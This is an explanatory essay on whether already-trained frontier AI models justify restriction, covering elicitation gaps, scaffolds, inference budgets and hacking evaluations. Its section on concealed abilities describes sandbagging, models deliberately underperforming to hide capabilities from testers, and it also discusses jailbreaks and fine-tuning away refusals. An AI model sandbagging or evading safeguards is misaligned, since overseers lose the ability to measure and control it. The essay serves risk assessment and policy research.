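# Should frontier AI be restricted even if progress stopped today? The danger of models that already exist

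## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

If AI progress stopped today, would there still be good reason to restrict the most capable general-purpose models? These models are commonly called "frontier AI". They write and debug code, answer expert-level science questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

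Most people who want frontier AI restricted are worried about future systems. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) gives three reasons for alarm: AI already surpasses human abilities in important domains, leading companies keep improving it rapidly, and nobody knows how to keep its behaviour reliably in line with human goals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved these control problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means building ever stronger models. Even the essay *Keep The Future Human*, which says many AI risks are already under way with existing systems, goes straight on to how much worse they would be with dramatically more powerful ones.

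Take the continued improvement out of this picture, and on one view enough remains to justify restrictions. Nobody seems to have written that view down in a single canonical form. Its parts turn up separately, in work on regulation, on published models, on hacking and on biosecurity. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Trained models persist. A finished model is a file, and whoever holds the file can keep it, copy it and run it.
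2. Some existing models have dangerous capabilities. They can help a person do severe harm, or do much of the work themselves once someone gives them the right tools.
3. Part of that capability is still out of sight or out of reach. Testers have not drawn all of it out, and many people who would misuse it do not yet have it.
4. Defences are not ready.
5. So there are grounds for restricting frontier AI now, whatever anyone believes about future progress.

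The last step also depends on the usually unstated assumption that some available restriction would reduce the harm by enough to justify its drawbacks. A ban on a file that thousands of people have already downloaded could fail to do this even if everything else on the list is true.

### What a model is, and why it persists

A modern AI model is a neural network, and networks differ mostly in their weights, a very large set of numbers. The weights determine how strongly the network's units act on one another, and so which output follows from a given input. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training in stages. Developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (pre-training), and then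 refine the result (post-training). Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that uses a smaller, more specific body of data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Running a finished model to produce a response to a user's prompt is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Copying one costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who holds the file containing its weights. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can monitor what they do, turn some of them away, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper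 on how to release such models, says they "come with no undo button". Hosting sites can take their copies down, which Bengio and colleagues think does hinder casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy.

The claim that the danger persists is hardly disputed for open-weight models, but it is weaker for closed models, because the owner can delete the file or lock it away. Unless somebody steals a closed model, the danger lasts only as long as the owner keeps running it.

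### What makes a finished model dangerous

*Residual capability* means what an already trained model can do, or can be made to do, without anyone training a new one. Existing models have a good deal of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that safety evaluations commonly reveal high-risk capabilities in cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge, long tasks and the circumvention of safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the best models up to 60% above its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

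Scores like these fall short of showing that anyone would come to harm. A person planning an attack also has search engines, textbooks and older software, so what matters is uplift, meaning how much better that person does with the model than with the other resources available. *Marginal risk* applies the same comparison to society as a whole. It is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools and models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers base their reasoning on marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that each release in a series can look acceptable by this measure while the total risk climbs, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

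Developers use safeguards to keep users from getting at a model's harmful capabilities. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these protections and makes the model produce, say, instructions for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate even though developers have made models more robust. Open-weight models are easier to attack, because a little fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals and nobody is monitoring. A capability that only safeguards hold back therefore still counts as part of the model's residual capability.

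The argument also covers capabilities that existing models have but nobody has found yet. Much of what a model can do depends on its scaffold (also called a harness), the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the chance to try again. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning that at release neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, or therefore the full range of ways it could be misused. Willison quotes the remark in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*. More recently, UK AISI said that some of its own measurements understate what models can do because, to keep results comparable, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a simple scaffold. The *elicitation gap* is the shortfall between what a test draws out of a model and what the best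 available methods would draw out.

The amount of harm also depends on what defenders know and how quickly they install fixes. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that usually has a fix but remains open on every machine where the fix has not been installed. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix's publication and its installation. A model can help attackers by finding new zero-days. It can also help them attack sooner by turning published fixes into working attacks, which does the most harm where the patch gap is long.

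*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy for the United States from the Washington research institute CSIS, says little time is left to repair the weaknesses in American cyber defences now that models with remarkable hacking abilities exist. But its central thesis is that, with enough coordination, the same technology could transform defence for the better. Bengio and colleagues looked at society's preparations more widely, from the screening of DNA orders to plans for responding to cyberattacks, and judged them "uneven and largely untested". Their judgement supports the claim that defences are not ready, but it is much weaker evidence about how long they will stay that way.

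### Three ways for progress to stop

"If progress stopped today" can mean at least three things. In a *frontier halt*, the leading developers stop training new models, while others continue to do so. In a *general halt*, nobody trains new models, but people can still improve prompts, tools and scaffolds, fine-tune existing models and spend more on computing. In a *complete halt*, no AI system improves, but existing ones come into wider use.

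Suppose a company owns a closed model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them, but only with an elaborate scaffold and a large computing budget. The company lets only vetted security firms use the model.

Under a frontier halt, every premise holds. The model persists, it is dangerous, few people have it, and hospitals are slow to patch. But the company's trailing competitors keep training, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so someone else may soon publish a model that does the same thing. That danger is real, but it comes from a model that does not exist yet, so anyone who relies on it is again relying on a forecast of progress.

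A general halt removes that help, but the premises still hold. Nobody builds a second such model, but people write better scaffolds, computing gets cheaper, and somebody fine-tunes an existing open model for the same job. Attacks on hospitals could become easier for years without anyone training a new model. The argument is most distinctive on this reading, although it still needs the modest prediction that people will get more out of the models they have.

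Under a complete halt, any abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of the model remain latent. Access to the model is still scarce, but the company could open it to everyone or a thief could copy it, giving many more people the same fixed ability. Meanwhile, hospitals can keep patching their systems. Because the model's skill no longer improves, each repaired flaw is a lasting gain, at least until new software brings new flaws. The premise about defences therefore weakens over time, and the argument may support only a temporary restriction.

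The boundaries between these terms are less clear than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues write that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A rule that stopped only the giant pre-training runs would let much of that progress continue. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also blurs the boundaries. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A general halt rules out distillation into a brand new student but allows it into an existing open model, because that counts as fine-tuning.

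The three halts also differ in how likely they are. A few companies could bring about a frontier halt by agreeing among themselves. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. A general halt would require more, since it covers everybody. A complete halt is useful mainly as a thought experiment, because it isolates the danger that comes from spread alone.

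### What there is to restrict

"Restrict frontier AI" is just as ambiguous. A restriction can apply at five points in the life of a model:

- Training. A government could cap the computing power that goes into a training run, or require a licence before it starts.
- Internal use. Developers put models to work inside their own companies, sometimes well before any release, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about models at this stage.
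- Access. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it and for what. The range runs from nobody, through a chatbot or a programming interface, to customers who may fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Under a staged release, vetted users come first and others follow later or with limits.
- Publication of weights. The owner can decline to publish, and can do so for as long as it likes, but it can decide to publish only once.
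- Later modification. This covers fine-tuning, the removal of safeguards and connection to new tools. A company can police it for a closed model. For an open one the law would have to reach individual users or the sites that host modified copies.

The limits on development in this list would have little effect if progress had already stopped. Under a general or complete halt, nobody is training new models, so a cap on training runs does nothing, however dangerous the existing models are. Under a frontier halt, a cap would still bind the followers. The premises most directly support controls on access, publication and modification. One could also treat the danger of today's models as a warning about future ones, but that is a different argument because it relies on a forecast, and the case for and against limits on training needs to be weighed separately. Someone who expects progress to stall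 has a reason to care less about training caps, but no reason yet to care less about who can use existing models.

### Where the argument comes from

The closest earlier argument is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with two dozen authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that three problems make frontier models hard to regulate.

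The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during training, and testers cannot try every task that a general-purpose model might be good at. More abilities can surface after release. Users found, for example, that language models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, and models improved further when given a search engine or a calculator. The deployment safety problem is that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use. People find ways around trained refusals, and whether an output does harm may depend on a context the developer never sees. The same skill at writing persuasive text can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. The proliferation problem is that models spread through publication, theft or imitation. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within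 a week users had posted them on several websites. Because running a model is far cheaper than training one, many more people can afford to misuse a model than could have built it.

Almost none of this depends on further progress. The exception is imitation, where a rival trains its own model, because a general halt would end that. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted oversight to continue after release, with a new risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged. But they did not claim that existing models were dangerous. Their threshold was a severe risk to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological weapons, and they wrote that the models then in use did "not yet appear" to reach it. They based their case on the next generation of models, which they thought regulators should prudently assume might reach that threshold.

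Three years later, the evaluations described in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* give some support for restating that forecast as a claim about the present. But "high-risk" in a 2026 evaluation may not mean what "severe" meant in 2023, and a test result does not show that harm has occurred. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not happened, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning seems too strong. Years of availability without a catastrophe are some evidence that the older open models are safe, because many people have had time to abuse them, but very little evidence about models that were released last month or that only vetted users have been able to use.

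A second line of writing asks what policymakers should do if progress levels off, and it is mostly concerned with risks other than those of existing models. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that a plateau leads to complacency, as few new harms appear, earlier warnings look like false alarms, and industry presses for looser rules. Meanwhile, computing power and energy supply keep growing, so progress can be explosive once it resumes. Adoption grows too, and a later, flawed generation of AI would arrive in a society that already depends on such systems. His remedy was to build up regulators' expertise, which is useful whichever way progress goes. He worried about the jump at the end of the plateau and did not claim that the models of 2024 were themselves a reason for restrictions.

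Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a plateau scenario in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications and models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026. A halt today would leave AI considerably more capable than that. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* took signs in 2024 that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns as a reason to doubt that AI threatens human existence. That evidence no longer holds, since Bengio and colleagues report that more computing in initial training continues to improve models. Even a real slowdown would affect what future models can do without settling what people can do with the present ones.

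### Economic change and catastrophic harm

Explicit discussions of a sudden stop in AI progress do not always support restricting existing models. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, considers such a stop in the essay *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*. He thinks existing AI would still "gradually transform the world over the course of years", much as smartphones and the internet did, with large changes to the economy, politics and daily life. He does call for international restrictions, but on the development of AI that can outthink people, because he sees a danger of human extinction from those future systems.

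One can accept all of that and still reject the argument for restricting existing models, or reject it and accept the argument. Economic change depends on adoption by millions of firms and households. It takes years, people can see it coming, and governments can respond with taxes, retraining or labour law. A catastrophic attack may need only one capable group with access to one model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, following an earlier international assessment, sorts AI harms by the state of the evidence. The evidence was already clear in 2025 for scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias and privacy violations. It was unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The claims in this second group still need separate evidence, because proof of job losses would not show that anyone can build a weapon.

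Catastrophes also vary in severity. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, summarising a discussion in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one contributor saw no realistic path from present-day capabilities to the death of everyone, though another was more cautious. The article also lists AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and critical infrastructure among the ways existing AI could cause deaths. An argument confined to existing models is strongest when it relies on harms of that size, which are severe enough to justify considerable restriction without any claim about extinction.

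## How much more a finished model can be made to do

Testers measure a model at one moment, with one set of tools and a limited budget. If their tests show nearly everything today's models can do, ending all training would keep the danger close to the level they measured. But if the tests miss a lot, people could keep finding new dangerous uses for years without any change to the weights. The evidence so far suggests that models can improve greatly on some tasks without further training, and hardly at all on others.

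### Ways to get more from the same weights

The easiest way to get more out of a finished model is to change the prompt. A user can put a few solved examples before a question or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Tools, such as a terminal for running code, let the model do more. The scaffold that connects the model to its tools can be as simple as a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and acts again.

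A user can also let the model work for longer. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), which can cut long tasks short. Many scaffolds get round this limit by compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its earlier work and continues from that summary. The tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, so that a single run could continue for 5 million to 30 million tokens.

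The user can start many short runs instead of one long one and keep whichever succeeds. This helps only if a person or program can tell success from failure.

Fine-tuning goes further than the other methods because it changes the weights, though it usually adds very little training.

A frontier halt and a general halt both leave all these methods open. A complete halt would close most of them, but only partly. People could still copy the best existing prompts and scaffolds, though nobody would write better ones. Runs would get no longer than current systems allow, but the number of attempts would keep growing because more people would be running the model. Copies that had already been fine-tuned would keep circulating after fine-tuning stopped.

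A real halt would probably need a separate rule for fine-tuning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and its technical governance team has proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the proposal sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ for post-training.

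### What the gains are worth in training compute

A better prompt might add ten points on a maths test, and a web browser might add ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such gains by converting them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and the same model with an added technique scores p*, then C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

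Most of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds, based on cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it. For example, Cobbe and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) write 100 answers to each maths problem, and fine-tuned a second model to pick the answer most likely to be right. Together, the two beat a model with 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much computing to train, so the technique helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have.

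The table gives some of the estimates that Davidson and colleagues made.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
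| An agent scaffold that searches through possible solutions | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| 100 answers and a model to choose among them | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science benchmarks, more than 67 on maths | about 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning such a model would therefore typically cost less than $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning in the survey, at less than 0.01% of the training cost, would be under $5,000. A great many organisations could afford these sums, though very few could afford to train the model itself.

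The numbers are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data largely from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had an incentive to pick tasks on which it worked. Giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training tends to improve performance generally. Davidson and colleagues estimated some gains by extending a trend line; one of these estimates was 1.2 million, and they say that some of the results look implausible. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to extrapolate the numbers, concluded that there was too little data and called for experiments on how well the techniques combine and on dangerous capabilities in particular.

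Adding these gains to the score of a 2026 model would also be wrong, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release. A good part of what users could add in 2023 is already there. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with its earlier GPT-4o and found a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three maths and science benchmarks.

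More recent work has examined how far users can make up for less training by using more compute when the model runs. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute (about 1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same score. In the example behind this estimate, a set of hard science questions, the less trained model needed only 14 times as many tokens, 1.6 million compared with 111,300. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

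In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training did better with the same number of tokens. If this holds generally, each existing model has a limit on its performance that more running time won't raise.

Falling prices would let more people reach that ceiling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a composite index of AI benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year. But that figure tracks the cheapest model available at each date, and many of those models were new and smaller. A general halt would end the savings from new models, leaving only those from cheaper chips and more efficient software.

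### One model, two harnesses

Some of the largest recent differences appear on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score reflects how few actions that takes compared with a human.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the weights.

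OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own model, but the foundation that runs the benchmark has since found the same kind of effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on a harness that preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. The two runs used different reasoning-effort settings, but at the maximum setting used for the 62.7% run, Astra still scored 98.6% on the second harness. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% there, above its best result on the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

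OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so ordinary customers had the stronger version and only the testers had the weaker one. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. But the gap is between the test and normal use, and it closes once testers copy the normal set-up, so it does not follow that every model has a third of its ability hidden.

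There seems to be much less to gain where a test already uses a sensible scaffold. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, normally uses simple scaffolds of its own. In its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's default scaffolds with the two models tried, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Despite this check, the essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR's simple scaffolds had led it to underestimate the best systems since May 2025, when the two products came out. The essay now carries a correction. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues did find that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can outperform a general-purpose one, but they call their evidence tentative.

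The most likely explanation for the contrast is that the standard ARC harness deprived models of the memory of their own reasoning, which they depend on, and METR's scaffolds did not. If so, new scaffolds will help most on tasks where existing ones still lack something models need, but nobody can say in advance how many such tasks there are.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, shows that hacking tests can miss much of what a model can do simply because they stop too early. The institute and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each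 further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because a tester has to run many tasks, many times each, to get a reliable estimate, while an attacker may need only one run to succeed.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from later in 2026, extends the finding. It reports time horizons, meaning how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models on short hacking exercises, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. It rose because longer tasks take more tokens. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a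 week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens when UK AISI tested it on simulated networks.

Results in other subjects were mixed. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. This fits the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found on other benchmarks. If AISI is right, the hacking results may not carry over to biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment.

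A model that rarely succeeds at a task is likely to succeed at least once if it can try enough times. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure.

That sum assumes that every attempt is independent and every target equally hard. If half of the targets are instead impossible for the model and it succeeds in 4% of attempts on the rest, the average is still 2%. But over 100 attempts on one target picked at random, the chance of success is half of 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 49%. A thousand attempts would bring the chance close to 100% under the original assumptions, but it could never exceed 50% in this case. Someone who knows only the average success rate cannot tell which case applies, so testers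 need to report results for each task separately.

The difference matters less to an attacker who does not care which system they break into. One attempt on each of 100 unrelated systems gives about an 87% chance of at least one success in both cases. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a real defender, such as a bank, might well respond before an attacker had failed that many times.

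### Abilities that a model conceals

A test can miss a model's ability because the tester did not try hard enough to draw it out. More troublingly, the model may have an ability but not show it when asked, either because a developer trained it that way or because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Natural examples are rare, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made artificial ones in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faulty code.

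Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, although multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, sometimes even when each had its own password. Putting solved examples in the prompt did not work, so a tester who could only send prompts would have missed the ability.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a mediocre model, it outperformed that model but often stayed well short of its real ability, however many examples they added.

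Reinforcement learning, also tested in the same study, needs no demonstrations. The model produces its own answers, and training reinforces those a grader marks as correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming if the locked model's visible performance was good enough to begin with. It did much worse in maths when the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever solved a problem, because it had too few correct answers to reinforce. It failed completely when the locked model produced random text.

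The ease of unlocking a model's abilities helps testers, and it equally helps anyone else who has the weights and a few good examples. However, someone who can write expert demonstrations of a dangerous task needs the model's help less than a novice does. No human can write demonstrations of a skill beyond human ability, so unlocking such a skill would require reinforcement learning, which is less reliable.

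A model that holds back by itself might be harder to unlock than these were. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models directly on the strong behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. They also found that demonstrations from a subject in which the model wasn't locked did little to unlock it in other subjects. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* shows why that could matter. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on just one task, and that task is among the five used for testing, the fine-tuning never trains the model on it. A model might also imitate demonstrations faithfully during training and then hold back in the test, if it could recognise that it was now continuing its own text.

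Redwood Research nevertheless doubted that the models of the time could do this reliably, and explained why it might be hard to hide. A sudden dip below the trend of earlier models would look suspicious, as would failure on easy problems by a model that solves hard ones. A model that held back across a whole field to avoid standing out would be working against all the engineers trying to improve it there. Whether models can do this reliably needs to be tested again with each generation. The reasons it might be hard to hide depend less on the date, but they apply only to abilities whose normal level testers can predict.

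### When a test puts a ceiling on the risk

To claim that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, a developer needs an upper limit on what the model could do in the world. A test result is only a lower limit, since a better method might have drawn out more ability. Redwood Research explains when a developer can justifiably infer an upper limit from a test result.

The developer must replace each source of danger with a stand-in that is at least as capable. For misuse, the stand-in is a team of testers who play the attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the terrorists, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning. If they cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists very likely cannot either. For sandbagging, the stand-in is a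 version of the model fine-tuned to do the dangerous task as well as it can.

This reasoning applies to what Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, which resembles a complete halt in the terms used here. Under a general halt, the test result goes out of date as people publish better methods. The owner of a closed model can rerun the tests every few months and tighten access if the results get worse, while the publisher of an open model can rerun them but can no longer restrict access. A test before publication would have to allow for everything outsiders might later invent, and no team of contractors could find all the methods that the world's AI researchers might.

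One answer is the "safety buffer" suggested by Davidson and colleagues, in which protective measures begin below the level of ability that testers consider dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also recommend margins, and note that better scaffolds can call for new safeguards even when the model stays the same. But they found that the safety policies of twelve AI companies generally failed to define how much risk was acceptable, and without that definition there is nothing to measure a margin from. It is also hard to decide how large the margin should be. On UK AISI's hacking exercises, a larger token budget alone multiplied the time horizon by seven. A buffer wide enough to cover that increase would restrict many models that turned out to be harmless. It would also be mostly unnecessary on a test like HealthBench.

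### Is the untapped part large?

People who study these methods disagree about how much more finished models can be made to do. Those who think it is a lot point out that when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do. Since then, developers have hurried from each model to the next without finding the limits of the last one. In three years people will presumably know much better how to use today's models, even though nobody can list the missing abilities now. If this is right, a developer who waits for a test to show a dangerous ability before acting will act too late.

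Sceptics reply that developers have already collected most of the easy gains. Since GPT-4, developers have used far more reinforcement learning, which builds into the weights much of what users once had to coax out with clever prompts. Sceptics ask for a concrete task that current models fail at but could do with a better scaffold. In their experience, models usually fail because they do not understand the problem, for instance a difficult bug in unfamiliar code. They make an exception for messy work without clear right answers, which is harder to reward in training. They also accept that enormous inference budgets might give people the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but they expect this to be too expensive to be practical.

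Reasoning models are evidence for both sides. Their success showed that developers could have got much more out of earlier models, but it also means that some of those gains have now been made. The sceptics now look too confident about price, at least for hacking, since UK AISI's long runs cost tens of dollars at most. Their doubts about scaffolds have held up better, given METR's results.

The most direct way to settle the matter would be to apply today's best methods to a model from 12 or 18 months ago and see whether it catches up with current models. UK AISI's results give a partial answer, because older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did. That supports the sceptics' view that extra effort will not turn an old model into a new one. But it also means that, at least in hacking, the newest models have the most untapped capability. Testers have also had the least time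 to study them.

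## Tests of hacking ability in existing models

Hacking tests provide the most direct evidence that some existing models are dangerous. A computer can usually check whether a break-in worked, so testers can repeat an attempt many times and agree on the result. But the tests range from small puzzles to simulated company networks, and a high score on one may be weak evidence of how the model would do on another, let alone against a real target.

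### From puzzles to company networks

The simplest tests are puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a short piece of text (the flag) in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to use the weakness to retrieve it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Puzzles are easy to mark and make models easy to compare over time, but each one tests a skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use. They are also now too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that by May 2026 Mythos Preview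 was solving the institute's six longest exercises every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

Other tests use known flaws. The tester gives the model a program with a real flaw that its maintainers have since fixed, and asks for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should forbid. This shows whether a model can write an exploit for a known flaw, but not whether it can find flaws. Testers can use the same flaws for every model, though a model may have learned about a flaw, or even a published exploit for it, from its training data.

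A model that finds a zero-day, a flaw nobody knew about, cannot have memorized it. But searches for zero-days are hard to score because there is no list of the flaws a model should find. A model may find nothing because it is weak or because the software is sound, and a person may still have to judge how serious any flaw it does find is.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete many steps to get from a starting machine to a goal, such as control of the whole network. This kind of test comes closest to a full attack. But good ranges take months to build, so there are few of them. The results also depend heavily on which defences the builders include.

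### Anthropic's search for unknown flaws

The best-known evidence about zero-days comes from Anthropic's tests of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing before the company announced the model in April.

The testers used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, Claude Code, and asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and produced either a report or a statement that it had found nothing. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the testers gave each copy a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read each report and filtered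 out the trivial ones. The model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt, so a person with access to it would have needed little skill in building scaffolds to repeat the search.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so $20,000 is a better estimate of what an attacker would pay.

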